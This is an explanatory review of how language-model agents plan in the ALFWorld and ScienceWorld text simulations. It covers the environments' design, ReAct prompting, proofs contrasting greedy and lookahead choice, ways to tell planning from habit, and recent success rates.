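# Goal-directed and heuristic planning by language-model agents in simulated households and science labs

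## Text versions of households and science labs, and the agents that act in them

A language-model agent is a large language model that runs in a loop. A program gives the model a text description of a situation, the model writes a command, the program carries it out and adds the result to the text, and the cycle repeats. Researchers build such agents to browse the web, write software or direct robots, and they need test environments that take few resources to run. Text simulations meet this need because the whole world is a small program that accepts typed commands and prints sentences.

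Most of the evidence on whether language-model agents plan comes from two of these simulations, ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. ALFWorld simulates a home, where the agent does chores such as cleaning a mug and putting it in a cabinet. ScienceWorld simulates a house with a workshop and a greenhouse, where the agent carries out elementary-school experiments such as melting a substance. In both, an agent can succeed in two ways. It may choose a command because it has predicted that the consequences lead to the goal (goal-directed planning), or because the command usually fits similar situations (a heuristic policy). The two can produce the same list of commands, and how often they do depends on what the environments require.

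### ALFWorld

*ALFRED* (Shridhar, Han and colleagues, 2019) collected some 25,000 English instructions for household chores in a visual simulator, where an agent sees images and moves in small physical steps. *TextWorld* (2018) introduced an engine that generates text games. *ALFWorld* (Shridhar, Yuan and colleagues, 2020) combined the two by building a text game with matching objects and goals for each ALFRED scene, so that agents could learn chores in text with less computation and then carry them out in the visual simulator. Most language-model work on ALFWorld has since used only the text games.

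The games cover 120 rooms, split evenly among kitchens, bedrooms, bathrooms and living rooms. Each room has fixed receptacles (a fridge, a drawer, a countertop) and movable objects (an apple, a mug). The games include six task types.

| Task type | Example of a goal | Training tasks | Seen test | Unseen test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | put some mug on shelf | 790 | 35 | 24 |
| Examine in light | look at book under the desklamp | 308 | 13 | 18 |
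| Clean and place | put a clean knife in drawer | 650 | 27 | 31 |
| Heat and place | put a hot potato in fridge | 459 | 16 | 23 |
| Cool and place | cool some pan and put it in countertop | 533 | 25 | 21 |
| Pick two and place | put two pencil in drawer | 813 | 24 | 17 |
| All | | 3,553 | 140 | 134 |

"Seen" test tasks take place in rooms from the training set, with the objects moved around, while "unseen" tasks take place in new rooms with different layouts. The six task types, the commands and the physical rules stay the same in both, so a good score on the 134 unseen tasks is evidence that an agent can handle new rooms, but little evidence that it can handle new types of task.

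Every game opens with a list of the room's numbered receptacles, without their contents, followed by the goal. The agent can then `go to` a receptacle, `open` or `close` it, `take` an object from it or `put` one in it, `use` a lamp, and `clean`, `heat` or `cool` an object. It can also examine things and check what it is carrying. Some of these commands combine several actions from the visual simulator, where heating an apple means putting it in the microwave and switching the microwave on. The agent therefore mostly has to decide the order of the large steps and search for objects.

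In *TALES*, a comparison of text-game environments, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) point out that an ALFWorld task gives a reward of 1 on completion and nothing before that. The usual measure is therefore the success rate, the share of tasks the agent completes within a step limit, commonly 50 actions. ALFRED also has a measure of partial completion, which Shridhar and colleagues report for their visual tests. If the goal is to put a hot potato on the countertop, an agent that puts a cold one there meets one of three conditions. The success rate treats that agent the same as one that never left its starting position.

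### Complete rules, partial view

The text of each game describes a formal model, which Shridhar and colleagues define in PDDL, the Planning Domain Definition Language, a standard notation for planning problems. A PDDL description lists the facts that can hold in a world and, for each action, the facts it requires (its preconditions) and the facts it changes (its effects). When the player stands at a closed microwave with a mug inside, the state contains facts such as at(player, microwave), in(mug, microwave) and closed(microwave). Opening the microwave replaces closed(microwave) with open(microwave) and leaves the other facts unchanged. Heating an apple requires the player to be at the microwave with the apple in hand, and its effect is that the apple is hot.

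A classical planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from the starting facts to a state in which the goal holds. Given the full state and these rules, it can solve the task without any other information about kitchens. The text engine already contains a classical planner, Fast Downward, which it uses to track the game's state. According to *Learning to Reason over Scene Graphs* (2023), ALFRED supplies a PDDL problem and a high-level plan for every sample in the dataset.

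An ALFWorld task, then, is easy as a planning problem and doesn't even require a planner. To produce demonstrations for training, Shridhar and colleagues used a hand-written script that works through a fixed list of subgoals. For a heating task, these are: find the object, pick it up, find the microwave, heat the object, find the receptacle, place the object. An agent could therefore achieve a high success rate in ALFWorld by learning six such lists and a sensible way of searching rooms.

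The difficulty for a language-model agent is that it receives neither the facts nor the rules. It sees only what is at its present location, and only the outside of a closed container. The standard formalism for this situation is the partially observable Markov decision process, which *A Survey of Text Games for Reinforcement Learning informed by Natural Language* (2021) writes as a tuple

$$\langle S, A, T, \Omega, O, R, \gamma \rangle.$$

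In ALFWorld terms:

- $S$ is the set of states. One state fixes where every object is, which doors are open, what the agent holds and whether the apple is hot.
- $A$ is the set of actions, here text commands.
- $T$ gives the probability of each next state, given the present state and an action.
- $\Omega$ is the set of possible observations, and $O$ determines which of them the agent receives.
- $R$ is the reward, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, is a discount that makes later rewards count for less.

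The agent aims to maximise the expected sum $\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, a_t)$. If it could see the state, it could choose its action from the state alone. But the text describes a closed fridge in the same words whether or not there is an apple inside, so the agent has to open the fridge and remember what was in it.

An agent's belief state is what it takes to be true of the room at a given moment. In the simplest version, this is a list of probabilities. Suppose an apple is equally likely to be in any of five places. If the agent checks the first and finds no apple, the probability for that place drops to zero and the probability for each of the other four rises from 20% to 25%. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) describes a component that makes these updates outside the language model, for both ALFWorld and ScienceWorld. The ordinary setup has no such component, so any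 belief state the agent has must come from the model's reading of the transcript.

### Heating an apple, command by command

In the run below, the goal is "heat some apple and put it in garbagecan". The run is constructed from ALFWorld's command and reply templates, with the replies shortened. Its heating step has the same form as a solved example in *StateAct* (2024), a study of prompting methods.

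| Step | Command | Result | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `go to countertop 1` | a bread and a knife | search |
| 2 | `go to fridge 1` | the fridge is closed | search |
| 3 | `open fridge 1` | an egg and a potato | search |
| 4 | `go to diningtable 1` | an apple and a mug | **subgoal met:** apple found |
| 5 | `take apple 1 from diningtable 1` | the agent picks up the apple | **subgoal met:** apple in hand |
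| 6 | `heat apple 1 with microwave 1` | "Nothing happens." | **rejected** |
| 7 | `go to microwave 1` | the microwave is closed | approach |
| 8 | `heat apple 1 with microwave 1` | the apple is hot | **subgoal met:** apple heated |
| 9 | `go to garbagecan 1` | the can is empty | approach |
| 10 | `put apple 1 in/on garbagecan 1` | reward of 1 | **goal met** |

An agent that knew where the apple was and what heating requires could skip four of the ten commands (steps 1, 2, 3 and 6) and finish the task in six. Similarly, Cui and colleagues report that walkthroughs for the 12 ALFWorld games in their collection average 5.83 commands. Most of a 50-step budget is for looking around and recovering from mistakes.

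Step 6 fails because the agent is still standing at the dining table. To heat the apple, the agent must walk to the microwave, but it need not open the door or put the apple inside, which common sense wouldn't suggest. *StateFlow* (2024), which guides an agent through ALFWorld with separate instructions for each stage, states this rule in its prompt. An agent without such help has to infer the rule from very little information, because ALFWorld's only error message is "Nothing happens". The agent gets the same message when it misspells a command, gives a wrong object number, names an object that isn't there or tries to pick something up with a full hand. It can hold one object at a time, so a task with two pencils takes two trips.

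An agent that always picks its most probable command tends to repeat a failed one, because the text has changed so little. BUTLER, the agent Shridhar and colleagues trained to imitate their script, had this problem, so they let it try alternative wordings after a failure. Without these alternatives, its success rate across all task types fell from 40% to 19% in seen rooms and from 37% to 22% in unseen ones.

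Many current test setups remove the problem by listing the admissible actions, meaning the commands that the simulator will accept at that moment, and asking the agent to choose one. *SAPO* (2026), a study of reinforcement learning for agents, does this in its ALFWorld prompts. At the dining table, such a list would include `take apple 1 from diningtable 1` but no heating command, so step 6 could not occur. The list spares the agent some of the reasoning, because a command appears only if its preconditions hold. The ALFWorld team tried training their agents with such lists but dropped them, because the agents overfitted without learning preconditions and then failed every task in the visual simulator. Success rates with and without the list are therefore not directly comparable, even on the same 134 tasks.

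### ScienceWorld

Wang, Jansen and colleagues (2022) built *ScienceWorld*, a text simulation, to test whether language models could carry out tasks they could answer questions about, such as melting an ice cube on a stove. It has 10 connected locations, including a kitchen, a workshop, a greenhouse and an outdoor area, and up to 200 types of object. Its 25 kinds of action combine with the objects into roughly 200,000 possible commands at each step, though only a small share of these make sense.

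The main difference between ScienceWorld and ALFWorld is that ScienceWorld's environment changes even when the agent does nothing. Heat passes between objects in contact, substances melt and boil at approximately their real temperatures, and plants grow through life stages if they have soil and water. The 30 task types cover ten topics, from changes of state and electrical circuits to Mendelian genetics, and come in about 7,200 variations that change the substance, the starting room or the furnishings. Half the variations of each task are for training, a quarter for development and a quarter for testing. Wang and colleagues divided the variations so that certain substances, animals and plants appear only in the development and test sets.

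One task asks whether a metal fork conducts electricity. The agent starts in a random room and goes to the kitchen, where it must first type `focus on metal fork`. This command declares which object the agent means to work on and has no physical effect. The designers included it so that an agent can't complete the task by accident. The agent then carries the fork to the workshop, where it finds a battery, wires, a light bulb and two answer boxes. It wires the fork into a circuit, one terminal at a time, and examines the bulb. The bulb is on, so the agent puts the fork in the blue box, and the score reaches 1.

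ScienceWorld gives partial credit for progress on a task. Each task has a few required goals plus between 2 and 15 optional ones, such as turning on the stove, and the total score runs from 0 to 1. A mean score of 0.5 may therefore describe an agent that finishes half its tasks, or one that gets halfway through all of them and finishes none. The optional goals also follow the standard solution, so the intermediate credit for boiling water favors using the stove, even though an agent may use a campfire instead.

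A capable agent might skip building the circuit and put the fork in the blue box because it already knows that forks are metal and metals conduct. Wang and colleagues anticipated this and paired some tasks with a second version in which the object has a name like "unknown substance B" and randomly generated properties. The agent can't recall the answer in that version, so it has to run the experiment. This pairing is a better way to distinguish recalling an answer from understanding the procedure than anything in ALFWorld. In 2022, however, the best agent averaged 0.17 across all tasks, and no agent was good enough to show the difference in performance between the two versions that the designers had expected.

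Mistakes in ScienceWorld can also be final. A plant without water dies, and an object that gets too hot catches fire and turns to ash unless someone puts the fire out. Cui and colleagues call a situation a "dead state" if the agent can no longer complete the task in that attempt, though it may restart the game on command. They find such states in ScienceWorld but not in ALFWorld. In the apple example, a bad command only wastes a step, so trial and error works well. Predicting consequences before acting matters much more when the only seed can die. ScienceWorld's tasks are also longer, with walkthroughs that average about 42 commands.

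Hidden information plays a smaller part in ScienceWorld than in ALFWorld. The map of the house never changes, and *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* reports that the objects needed for a task appear in a much narrower range of places. Roughly speaking, ScienceWorld tests long procedures that involve a little search, whereas ALFWorld mainly tests search, with only a short procedure to carry out.

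### The agent loop and ReAct

The agents in both environments' original papers were smaller networks that learned by imitation or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model according to reward. Neither environment was designed for prompted language models. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) introduced the format that most later agents use.

They begin with the bare loop. At step $t$ the agent has a context

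$$c_t = (o_1, a_1, \ldots, o_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, o_t),$$

which is the record of all observations and actions so far, and it picks its next action from a policy $\pi(a_t \mid c_t)$. With a language model this is very literal. The context is a long piece of text, and the action is the next line. ReAct's change is to enlarge the set of actions from $A$ to $A \cup L$, where $L$ is the space of all language. An element of $L$ is a thought. A thought doesn't touch the environment and brings back no observation; it only joins the context, so that $c_{t+1} = (c_t, \hat{a}_t)$, with $\hat{a}_t$ standing for the thought. It follows that a written thought can help in just one way, by changing the text from which the model produces its later commands.

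Dutta and Hsiao (2024), in *Towards Autonomous Agents*, describe how this runs in practice:

1. The prompt contains a one-line instruction, two exemplars (solved examples), the description of the new room, the goal and a "greater than" sign.
2. The model continues the text, and the program keeps only the first line.
3. If the line contains "think:", the program answers "OK." Otherwise the line goes to the simulator, which answers with an observation.
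4. The program appends the line and the answer to the prompt and calls the model again, for up to 50 steps.

The exemplars matter a lot here. For each ALFWorld task type, Yao and colleagues wrote thoughts by hand into the solutions to three training tasks. The thoughts break the goal into parts, note when a subgoal is complete, name the next one, and suggest where an object is likely to be. The exemplar for finding a lettuce lists the fridge first, then the dining table and so on. A model asked to heat an apple therefore has two complete solutions to other heating tasks in its prompt, with the subgoals named in order.

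On the 134 unseen tasks, PaLM-540B, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, completed 70.9% with this method, and OpenAI's text-davinci-002 completed 78.4%. Later papers tend to leave out that 70.9% is the result of the best of six prompts, one for each ordered pair of the three exemplars. The average was 57% and the worst 48%. The team picked the best prompt using the same tasks that they report, so 57% is the fairer estimate for PaLM-540B. They ran text-davinci-002 only with the best prompt. With the thoughts deleted from its exemplars, PaLM-540B reached 45% at best, and BUTLER 37%.

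Two transcripts from the paper show what the thoughts were meant to do. The goal is to put a clean knife on a countertop. Without thoughts, the agent finds a knife, walks to another countertop and tries to clean the knife from there. Nothing happens, for the same reason as in step 6 above, and the agent keeps moving between countertops until the transcript ends. With thoughts, the agent picks up the knife, writes that it now needs to go to the sink and clean it, and does so. The thought may not have caused the better action. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) instead attributes the improvement to the resemblance between the exemplar and the task.

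Nobody outside Google could run PaLM-540B, and OpenAI shut down text-davinci-002 in January 2024, so the original scores are now hard to reproduce. Liang, Cao and colleagues (2026) still use the method as a baseline in *Learning How to Remember*, where it completes 72.4% of the unseen tasks with the open model Qwen3-32B.

ReAct let the model decide when to think, and most of its commands in ALFWorld follow one another without written reasoning. Newer prompts, like the one in *SAPO*, require a thought block between "think" tags before every action, with the command between "action" tags. Agents therefore write much more reasoning per task, but its quality is uneven. In a run from *Tracking the Moving Frontier* (2026), an agent takes an apple out of a microwave, then writes in its next thought block that the apple is "already in the microwave". It then issues the command `heat apple 1 with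 microwave 1`, which the simulator accepts because the agent is standing at the microwave with the apple in its hand.

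## How planning toward a goal differs from following rules of thumb

A correct command, like the one in that run, is weak evidence that the agent predicted its effect. Better evidence has to come from situations where prediction and habit lead to different commands, and finding those situations requires exact definitions of prediction and habit.

### Local scores and simulated futures

*Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the two kinds of choice for a simplified world. (This is a different group from the Wang and colleagues who built ScienceWorld.) The agent sees the full state $s$, and each action $a$ leads to exactly one next state, $T(s,a)$. Every step earns a reward $\hat r$, which may be zero, and the return of a sequence of actions is the sum of its rewards.

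A heuristic policy gives each available action a local score $\hat u(s,a)$ and takes the action with the highest one:

$$\pi_{\text{heuristic}}(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat u(s,a).$$

Wang, Wu and colleagues call this a step-wise greedy policy. The policy can use any score. For a language-model agent, the natural choice is the probability that the model assigns to each command as the next line of text. This probability is high for commands that usually follow transcripts like the current one.

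A lookahead policy simulates instead. For each action it works out the next state, tries the actions available from there, and continues until it has covered $k$ steps. It then keeps the best total it found:

$$\tilde Q_k(s,a) = \max_{a_1,\ldots,a_{k-1}} \sum_{i=0}^{k-1} \hat r(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}), \qquad s_0 = s,\; a_0 = a.$$

The policy takes the action with the highest $\tilde Q_k$ and repeats the calculation in the new state. The calculation requires $T$ or a substitute. ALFWorld and ScienceWorld do not give the agent $T$, so a language model that looks ahead has to make its own predictions.

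In classical planning, a "heuristic" is an estimate of how far a state is from the goal, rather than a rule of thumb for choosing actions. On a grid, this might be the number of rows plus columns between the player and the exit, ignoring walls. Another common estimate comes from solving a simplified problem in which facts never stop being true, so an apple in the agent's hand also stays on the table. The planner uses the estimate to decide which simulated future to extend next, so a poor estimate mostly just slows the search. A heuristic policy doesn't simulate futures, so a poor score leads directly to a poor action.

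A small example shows how the two policies differ. Suppose an agent can take action A or B, and then one more step ends the task.

| Action | Local score | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.4 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The heuristic policy takes A and receives no reward. A lookahead policy with $k = 2$ takes B. With $k = 1$, it would compare only the rewards at step 1, which are equal, so it would not favor B.

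Language models often sample their commands instead of always taking the most probable one, which makes the result slightly less severe. An agent that chose in proportion to these scores would take B in 0.4/1.3, or about 31%, of attempts. It would make the right choice three times in a row only about 3% of the time, so an agent that can complete a short task despite this bias may fail at a long one.

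### Focusing too early in ScienceWorld

ScienceWorld's `focus on` command closely resembles action A. According to *PACE* (2026), a study of how often agents should reconsider their next actions, focusing on any object other than the one the task designates immediately ends the attempt with a score of −100, compared with 100 for a full solution.

*MemCompiler* (2026), which describes a memory system for agents, gives the example of a task to boil lead. The agent has to find the lead and then focus on it. If the agent is in the kitchen next to a sink, the command `focus on water` would end the attempt, even though it fits the situation well: the task calls for a focus command, and most writing about boiling is about water. Leaving to search other rooms looks like less progress, but the agent can still succeed.

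Sometimes an attempt continues even though the agent can no longer succeed. In *Learning to Act with World Models by Valuing What Comes Next*, Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a task in which the agent must focus on a non-living thing and then move it into a box. Air is a non-living thing, so the simulator accepts `focus on air` and the attempt goes on, but the agent can't move air into a box. From a state where the agent could either focus on air or go to the hallway, they let trained agents continue after each choice. None of the 24 continuations after focusing on air succeeded, compared with 19 of 24 after going to the hallway. The simulator's reply doesn't indicate the mistake, so the agent has to work out for itself that it won't be able to move air into the box.

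Agents can also answer before doing the experiment. In one of the measurement tasks that Wang, Jansen and colleagues designed for ScienceWorld, the agent heats a substance, reads a thermometer, and focuses on one of two answer boxes depending on whether the melting point is above a threshold such as 50°C. If the two answers are equally common, an agent that skips the measurement and picks a box will be right about half the time, so a single success is poor evidence that the agent planned.

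Researchers often warn their agents about the rule. *MemCompiler* prompts one model to intervene if another is about to focus on the wrong object. *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model* (2026) puts a similar warning in the prompt of the component that predicts how an attempt will end. Such a warning is a rule of thumb (find the object, then focus), and an agent that follows it avoids the mistake without having to predict the outcome.

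### The case against greedy choice

Wang, Wu and colleagues argue that step-by-step reasoning in language models amounts to greedily picking the step with the best local score, and that this is unreliable over long tasks. They support the second claim with three propositions.

According to the first, greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If a local score ranks action $a$ above action $b$ in some state, then for any task length of at least two steps and any positive $M$, there is a deterministic world in which the greedy policy earns 0 and the best policy earns at least $M$. The proof uses the world from the example above, with $M$ in place of 1. Each action leads to a state with a single exit. The exit after $a$ gives a reward of 0, and the exit after $b$ gives a reward of $M$. The greedy agent never reaches the second exit because its score ranks $a$ higher.

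Beam search keeps the best $B$ partial plans at each step instead of committing to one, but it can still discard a good plan early because it ranks them by the local scores they have collected so far. In the second proof, the agent can choose one good action with a score of 0 or any of $B+1$ decoys with a score of 1. The decoys fill the beam, so the search drops the good action before any reward appears. Adding more decoys defeats a wider beam in the same way. The construction requires a state with more than $B$ actions, because a beam with room for every action would drop none of them at the first step.

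The third proposition is that one step of lookahead beyond the action being considered is enough to solve the world from the first proof. The agent simulates $a$ and $b$, each with the exit that follows, and compares 0 with $M$. The calculation adds two rewards for each action, so it corresponds to $k = 2$ in the formula above.

Lookahead fails in a similar way when the reward is further off. Wang, Wu and colleagues show this with a world that pays only on the step just beyond the agent's view. For a task of $H$ steps in which the largest single reward is $R_{\max}$, an agent that looks $k$ steps ahead can fall short of the best return by at least

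$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor.$$

With 50 steps and $k = 2$, the agent misses 16 rewards. With $k = 9$ it misses four.

Each ALFWorld task has only one reward, which may be too many steps away for a short lookahead to find. The reward in the apple task takes at least six commands to reach, so an agent that looked three steps ahead from the start would find a return of zero for every command. To benefit from lookahead, it would need to simulate more steps or estimate how promising a half-finished task is.

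### Traps in knowledge graphs

Most of the experiments behind this argument use knowledge graphs, not household tasks. A knowledge graph is a network of facts in which links such as "born in" or "directed by" connect people, places and things. The agent starts at an entity named in a question and follows links until it reaches the answer. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave the agent a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a correct path, so nothing it needed was hidden. They kept the language model (Llama 3.1 8B by default) and the scoring the same and changed only how the agent chose its next link.

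They also identified "myopic traps" among the possible first steps. These are links that rank near the top by local score but lead somewhere much worse than another available link would, such as a region from which the agent can't reach the answer. The results below combine three sets of questions.

| Method of choice | Trap at first step | Average step of first error | Correct answer after an error |
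|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% |
| Beam search (8 paths) | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% |
| Lookahead (2 steps) | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% |

The methods performed equally well when the researchers forced a correct first step, but all of them failed when the researchers forced a trap instead. This supports the claim that many failures originate at the start, and that a little simulation prevents a good share of them.

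The size of the effect is less certain. On WebQSP, the set with the shortest paths, greedy choice had a trap rate of 51.8% and recovered from 6.1% of its errors. If those rates applied to every question, accuracy could not exceed about 51%, yet Wang, Wu and colleagues report at least 73.8% for greedy choice with the same model. Perhaps the trap rates come from a selected set of questions, or the model answers some questions from memory after losing the path. Beam search entered traps more often than greedy choice but answered more questions correctly on all three sets, so the trap rate alone predicts final success poorly.

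A bigger obstacle to applying these results to household agents is that "reasoning" in this experiment means taking the link with the highest score. The experiment shows that this greedy method is short-sighted in knowledge graphs, but it only assumes that a kitchen agent that writes out its reasoning chooses actions the same way.

### Where the proofs stop

The order of steps in the first proof matters. Wang, Wu and colleagues fix the score first and build the world afterwards, which lets them put the reward wherever the score doesn't point. They state that they do not assume the score reflects future return. If it does, the conclusion changes. Suppose the score of an action equals its long-run value, meaning the reward it earns now plus the best return available afterwards:

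$$\hat u(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) = \hat r(s,a,s') + \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a'), \qquad s' = T(s,a).$$

Greedy choice is then optimal, because the highest-scoring action is the first step of a best possible plan. In the small example, A would score 0 and B would score 1.

A learned value can help even when it is imperfect. Gao and colleagues used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the value of a state is the probability that the agent will succeed from there. They trained a network, called a critic, to estimate this probability, and had an ALFWorld agent propose four commands at each step. The agent completed 56.9% of 274 games when it took the most common of the four commands, and 70.4% when it took the command that led to the state with the highest estimated value. The same model proposed the commands in both cases. The researchers obtained those states by running each command in a copy of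 the game, so the agent looked one real step ahead and relied on the critic's estimate for everything after that.

The critic ranked only 57% of command pairs correctly when the two commands had different measured chances of success. But it ranked 11 of 12 pairs correctly when one command led to success in all three trial continuations and the other in none. Its noisy estimates may have helped so much because they were most reliable when the choice mattered most.

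An agent could also store such values for its actions and use them to choose without simulating anything. By the definitions above, it would be following a heuristic policy, even though the values reflect consequences. The prediction would have happened during training, which Wang, Wu and colleagues call offline planning. On familiar tasks, this agent would be indistinguishable from one that simulates. If the goal or the rules changed, the two would behave differently, because the stored values would still describe the old task.

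Written reasoning is a separate problem for the claim that language models choose greedily. In a thought block, a model can write that focusing on water would end the task, conclude that it needs lead, and go looking for some. It still produces this text one word at a time, but the text describes a simulated future and becomes part of the context before the model scores its next command. The score is therefore no longer fixed in the way the proof requires.

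In a comparison on ALFWorld, Wang, Wu and colleagues credit "partial" lookahead to an agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting. That agent completed 77.4% of tasks, while their own method, FLARE, which simulates futures explicitly, completed 77.8%. On the 200 tasks they describe, that gap is less than one task. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) could decode multi-step plans from a model's internal activity in a grid world before it had written any reasoning, so some lookahead may take place without written text.

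The proofs therefore do not settle whether language models can plan. They apply to agents that choose actions by a fixed local score, and only experiments can establish whether a particular agent does that.

### Four observations that could separate the two

A planner and a well-trained heuristic policy behave alike on familiar tasks, so a useful test has to include something unfamiliar. The definitions imply four kinds of observation that could distinguish the two.

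| What to observe | Example | Likely result of habit | Likely result of prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response to a changed goal | Put an unheated potato in the microwave | The agent heats the potato | The agent puts it in and does not heat it |
| Response to a changed rule | The stove no longer works | The agent keeps trying the stove | The agent looks for another source of heat |
| Recovery from error | A cold apple is in the garbage can, but the goal was a hot one | The agent stops or repeats its last steps | The agent takes the apple out and heats it |
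| Avoidance of an attractive dead end | The task is to boil lead, and water is at hand | The agent focuses on the water | The agent searches for the lead |

Changing an agent's goal helps a tester distinguish planning from rules of thumb only if the agent has no routine for the new goal. On ALFWorld's six standard task types, an agent can do well by connecting the word "hot" with one routine and "cool" with another. A goal involving a microwave and an unheated potato is harder to meet this way, because the microwave normally goes with heating. Even capable agents sometimes act out of habit. In a grid world where a key had no use, the agent that Arghal and colleagues studied still picked it up in 17% of runs.

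ScienceWorld already includes some tasks with changed rules. Wang, Jansen and colleagues disabled common devices such as the stove in certain variations of the melting and boiling tasks, which forces the agent to find another method. The agent's first attempt to use the stove reveals little, because it has no way of knowing about the fault beforehand. Its later commands reveal more, because a planner that knows the stove stays cold should drop every plan that depends on it, including plans it has not tried yet.

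An agent that recovers from a failure may be following a learned repair routine rather than planning. BUTLER, the original ALFWorld agent, tried other wordings after a failed command, which did not require knowing why the command had failed. A stricter test would use a disturbance the agent has never met, such as an object that disappears from where the agent left it. Before counting a failure against the agent, a tester should also check that the task can still be solved within the step budget. Cui and colleagues found no dead states in ALFWorld, but Wang, Wu and colleagues write that some plausible actions there lead to irreversible dead ends.

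Attractive dead ends give the most direct evidence of planning, because the agent has to reject an action that its local score favors. A tester would first have to show that the action is attractive, for instance by checking that the model often proposes it when it has to answer immediately. The agent must also have had no warning in its prompt and no punishment for the same mistake in training. After enough ScienceWorld attempts that end at −100, an agent can learn to avoid early focusing just as it learns to open a fridge. A fairer test would use a trap that the agent has not encountered but could foresee from what it knows, such as mixing the only sample of a substance with water before measuring its melting point.

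## How often agents complete the tasks

Failure in a trap like this is informative only if the agent can usually complete the ordinary task. Published success rates on ordinary tasks range from 0% to over 90%. Part of that range comes from differences between models, but a surprising amount comes from how researchers set up the test.

### Results from late 2026

*Are Frontier VLM Agents Ready to Be Robot Generalists?* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared ten recent models on 1,000 tasks from many sources, including 73 ScienceWorld tasks in text and 20 ALFWorld tasks in the visual simulator. The agents wrote short Python programs that could each send several commands. In ScienceWorld, they had up to eight rounds of programming and 100 simulator steps. Each model attempted each task once and got no credit for partial completion.

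| Model | ScienceWorld, text (of 73) | ALFWorld, visual (of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 64 (88%) | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 59 (81%) | 6 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 52 (71%) | 16 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 45 (62%) | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43 (59%) | 9 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 38 (52%) | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 28 (38%) | 4 |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 11 (15%) | 3 |

In 2022 the best ScienceWorld agent earned an average of 17% of the available points, so completing 88% of tasks outright is a very large improvement. Astra attempted each of the 73 tasks once, so its score has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Its lead over Fable could therefore be luck, but its lead over GPT-6 Sol is far too large to be explained that way.

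The success rates in the ALFWorld column aren't comparable with those from text environments, because the agent has to find objects in images as well as plan.

The limit of eight rounds also matters. In one ScienceWorld task, the agent had to find an animal and move it. DeepSeek's model used three of its eight rounds to inspect the environment and ran out of rounds with 89 of its 100 steps unused. Opus finished the task by moving a blue jay egg, which counts as an animal. An agent that sent one command at a time would have had a very different limit and might have scored differently.

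Recent results for the text version of ALFWorld are lower than one might expect. In *Actor, Judge, or Teacher?* (2026), a general-purpose model listed as GPT Luna completed 55.2% of tasks, with one attempt at each. The percentages for each task type match the standard set of 134 unseen tasks, so the counts can be calculated from them. GPT Luna completed 51 of the 59 tasks in which the agent only has to find, move or look at objects, and 23 of the 75 in which it must also clean, heat or cool something. The best of the six models compared, which was designed specifically for choosing actions, completed 64.2% of tasks.

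### The TALES leaderboard

TALES covers older models, but it tests them on text versions of both environments, using the same prompt. Cui and colleagues use 12 ALFWorld games and 30 ScienceWorld games. They prompt the model to finish the game with the highest score, reply with a single short phrase, and try the `help` command when stuck. The prompt contains no examples, rules or list of admissible actions. Each attempt lasts up to 100 steps, and they repeat every game five times.

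The rows below come from Microsoft's leaderboard for TALES. The models date from 2025 or slightly earlier, so they are several generations old.

| Model | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|
| o3, low effort | 70.0% | 88.3% |
| o3, medium effort | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| o3, high effort | 81.7% | 93.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 83.3% | 76.5% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking | 81.7% | 72.4% |
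| GPT-4.1 | 83.3% | 76.1% |
| o1 | 28.3% | 80.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 26.7% | 67.3% |

The ALFWorld column shows success rates, while the ScienceWorld column shows average scores that include partial credit, so o3's 93.0% can't be compared with Astra's 88%.

Small differences in the ALFWorld column mean very little. Out of 60 attempts (five at each of 12 games), o3 completed 53 at medium effort and 49 at high effort, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed 50 with thinking and 49 without. Failing all five attempts at a single game lowers an agent's score by 8.3 percentage points, which is more than either gap.

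o1's results are odd if the difficulty lies mainly in planning long sequences. ScienceWorld walkthroughs are about seven times as long as those in ALFWorld, yet o1 did far better in ScienceWorld. Partial credit inflates its ScienceWorld score somewhat, but an agent can't average 80% without getting most of the way through most games.

The more likely explanation is how each simulator handles commands. ScienceWorld's parser, which interprets typed commands, accepts similar phrases for the same action, and its error messages indicate what kind of mistake the agent made. ALFWorld's parser is strict, and every failed command gets the same message, "Nothing happens". Cui and colleagues think this makes ALFWorld much harder for agents that work only in text. They didn't test a version of ALFWorld with better messages, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It fits the results for BUTLER,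 the original ALFWorld agent, which did much worse when it couldn't try alternative wordings.

### Listed commands and templates

Other researchers avoid the problem of wording by showing the agent which commands it can type. *The Cognitive Bandwidth Bottleneck* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this, testing 16 models on 100 tasks from each environment with a limit of 30 steps.

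In the first version, the agent sees every command the simulator will accept at that moment. There are 30 to 40 of these in ALFWorld and 400 to 600 in ScienceWorld. In the second version, the agent sees only templates, such as "move [OBJ] to [OBJ]", and has to fill in the objects. ALFWorld has 11 templates and ScienceWorld has 26.

All 16 models did better with the full list in ALFWorld, by an average of 33.4 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4 completed 87% of tasks with the list and 27% with templates. In ScienceWorld the result flipped: 13 of the 16 models did better with templates, and the average advantage was 8.1 points. (The published ScienceWorld results for GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-235B are identical, which is probably a copying error. Without those two models the advantage is 6.5 points, so the conclusion survives.)

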